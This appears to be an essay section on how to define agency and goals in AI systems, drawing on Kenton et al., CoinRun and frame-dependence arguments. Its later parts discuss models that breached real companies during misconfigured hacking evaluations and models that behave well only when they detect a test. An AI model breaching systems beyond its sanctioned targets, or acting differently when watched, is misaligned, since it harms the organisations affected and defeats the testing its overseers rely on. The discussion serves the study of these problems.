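So far we have assumed that a program has a goal if it reliably ends up somewhere, but reliability is not enough. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reliably blocks the water, and nobody thinks that this is its goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would be no different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit does meet it, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

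The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese has a 90 per cent chance of being on the right and a 10 per cent chance of being on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses only 75 per cent of the time, and otherwise slides the other way. If it chooses to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. We can change either the position of the cheese or the effect of the ice.

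| | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Chance if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese on the left 90% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Ice sends the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that learned about either change and switched to the left would be an agent. The same method distinguishes goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so reaching a particular square is only a means. Getting the cheese is the goal, because the mouse adjusts to where the cheese is even though getting it leads to nothing further in the example.

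An ordinary thermostat fails the test for being an agent. If somebody changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Such a program will not adapt once its weights are fixed after training, but training in different surroundings would have produced a different program.

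On this definition, the finished CoinRun program has no goal of its own, but the program together with its training has the goal of getting the coin, because moving the coin during training changes what the program learns to do. When Langosco and colleagues say that the program's goal is to go right, they are judging the finished program by the path it takes. Both accounts can be correct because they describe different systems.

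Whether this kind of agency is wide or narrow depends on the same choice. If a random number generator happened to produce a network with exactly the weights of the CoinRun program, the two networks would play identically, but the second would have no training process that would have adapted it to a different game. If a network counts as part of an agent because of how it came about, its agency is wide. If we count the training process as part of the system, any exact duplicate of the whole system is also an agent, so the system's agency is narrow. Treating Otto's notebook as part of his mind had the same effect.

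The goal may still be wide in another respect. If a twin of the mouse lived among a substance that only looked and smelled like cheese, the experiments that Kenton and colleagues describe would show that each mouse seeks the substance in its maze, but not what that substance is.

Some programs can also adapt while their weights stay fixed. A language model might read in its instructions that a command that used to copy files now deletes them, and choose another. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually adapt when somebody tells them about such a change. A model that did so reliably would seem to pass the test by itself.

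### Does it depend on how we look at it?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that a system is an agent only relative to a frame of reference. A frame is a set of choices about where the system's boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. To support their claim about the source of actions, they point out that Kenton and colleagues' method finds agents only relative to a choice of variables.

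Behaviour alone does not settle which goal an agent has. We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, or even that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Any behaviour is also consistent with a goal that gives no reward for any action, since every action is then equally good. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as preferring simple goals, or Dennett's test of whether attributing a goal is useful.

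A description can depend on which frame we choose without being wide. If the frame covers only what is inside a system, every exact duplicate of that system will get the same description.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to treating agency as "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". It looks for agency in how a system processes information, and holds that only the highest of three levels of processing makes agency possible. But somebody still has to decide where the system ends before measuring how it processes information.

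Abel and colleagues are right that we have to make these choices, but they go too far in calling them arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, not a proof, and it shows at most that several frames are available, not that they are equally good. Anyone who describes the CoinRun program as going right will predict its behaviour better than someone who describes it as going for the coin.

### A practice target that was real

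In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that some of its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The evaluations were meant to test whether a model could break into computer systems set up for practice.

A simplified case shows how wide and narrow descriptions apply. Two copies of a model receive the same instructions and the address of a computer to break into. The first copy's address belongs to a practice machine, but because of a mistake in the set-up, the second's belongs to a company's computer. As long as the computers send back the same replies, the copies are twins and will issue the same commands.

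A narrow description of the model specifies which commands it issues in response to which inputs. We can use it to predict that both copies will break in, but not to distinguish a successful exercise from a break-in at a company. A wide description includes that difference, which matters to the company, its customers and any court.

Anyone trying to forecast the next incident needs the narrow description, together with a separate check of what the model's connections lead to. A wide description of the goal could be misleading here. If we said that the model's goal was to break into practice machines, we might expect it to leave companies alone, but it cannot do so if it cannot tell them apart. For judging harm, it is the outside facts that matter most. (As with digging and finding gold, the better description depends on what we want to explain.)

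Judging the model itself, or its training, also requires knowing what it took its target to be, which the breach alone does not show. The model may have treated the company's computer as part of the exercise throughout. In that case it was trying to break into that computer only in the sense that Oedipus was trying to marry his mother. Or it may have carried on after seeing signs that the company was real. The damage could be the same in both cases, but the second would be a much worse sign about how the model behaves.

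### When the agent can tell

In the second possibility, the two copies are no longer twins, because one has read something that the other has not. They still have the same weights, but their inner states differ, so they may act differently from then on.

This matters for all testing of such models. Developers test one copy of a model and release others, relying on exact duplicates to respond alike to the same inputs. The inference from tests to real use fails if the two differ in a way the model can detect, such as an invented company name or a network with suspiciously few users. Dennett's improved thermostat suggests that this problem will grow as models gain more links to the world. A model that can search the web can check whether a company exists, whereas one that only reads a question has little evidence about whether it is being tested.

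Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects a test. Its test results will fit both the goal of behaving well and the goal of behaving well in tests, just as the CoinRun program's training results fitted both reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. No test that the model recognises can show which goal it has. But the difference between the two goals is inside the model, unlike the difference between water and twater, so it can show up in other ways. Researchers could disguise the test better, watch the model in real use, or use probes to look for inner activity that differs between tests and real use.

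Suppose a misconfigured evaluation includes a real company, and a model breaches it, thinking it is a practice target. The breach is weak evidence of what the model would do to a company it knew was real, but much better evidence of what will happen the next time a real target gets into a test by mistake.
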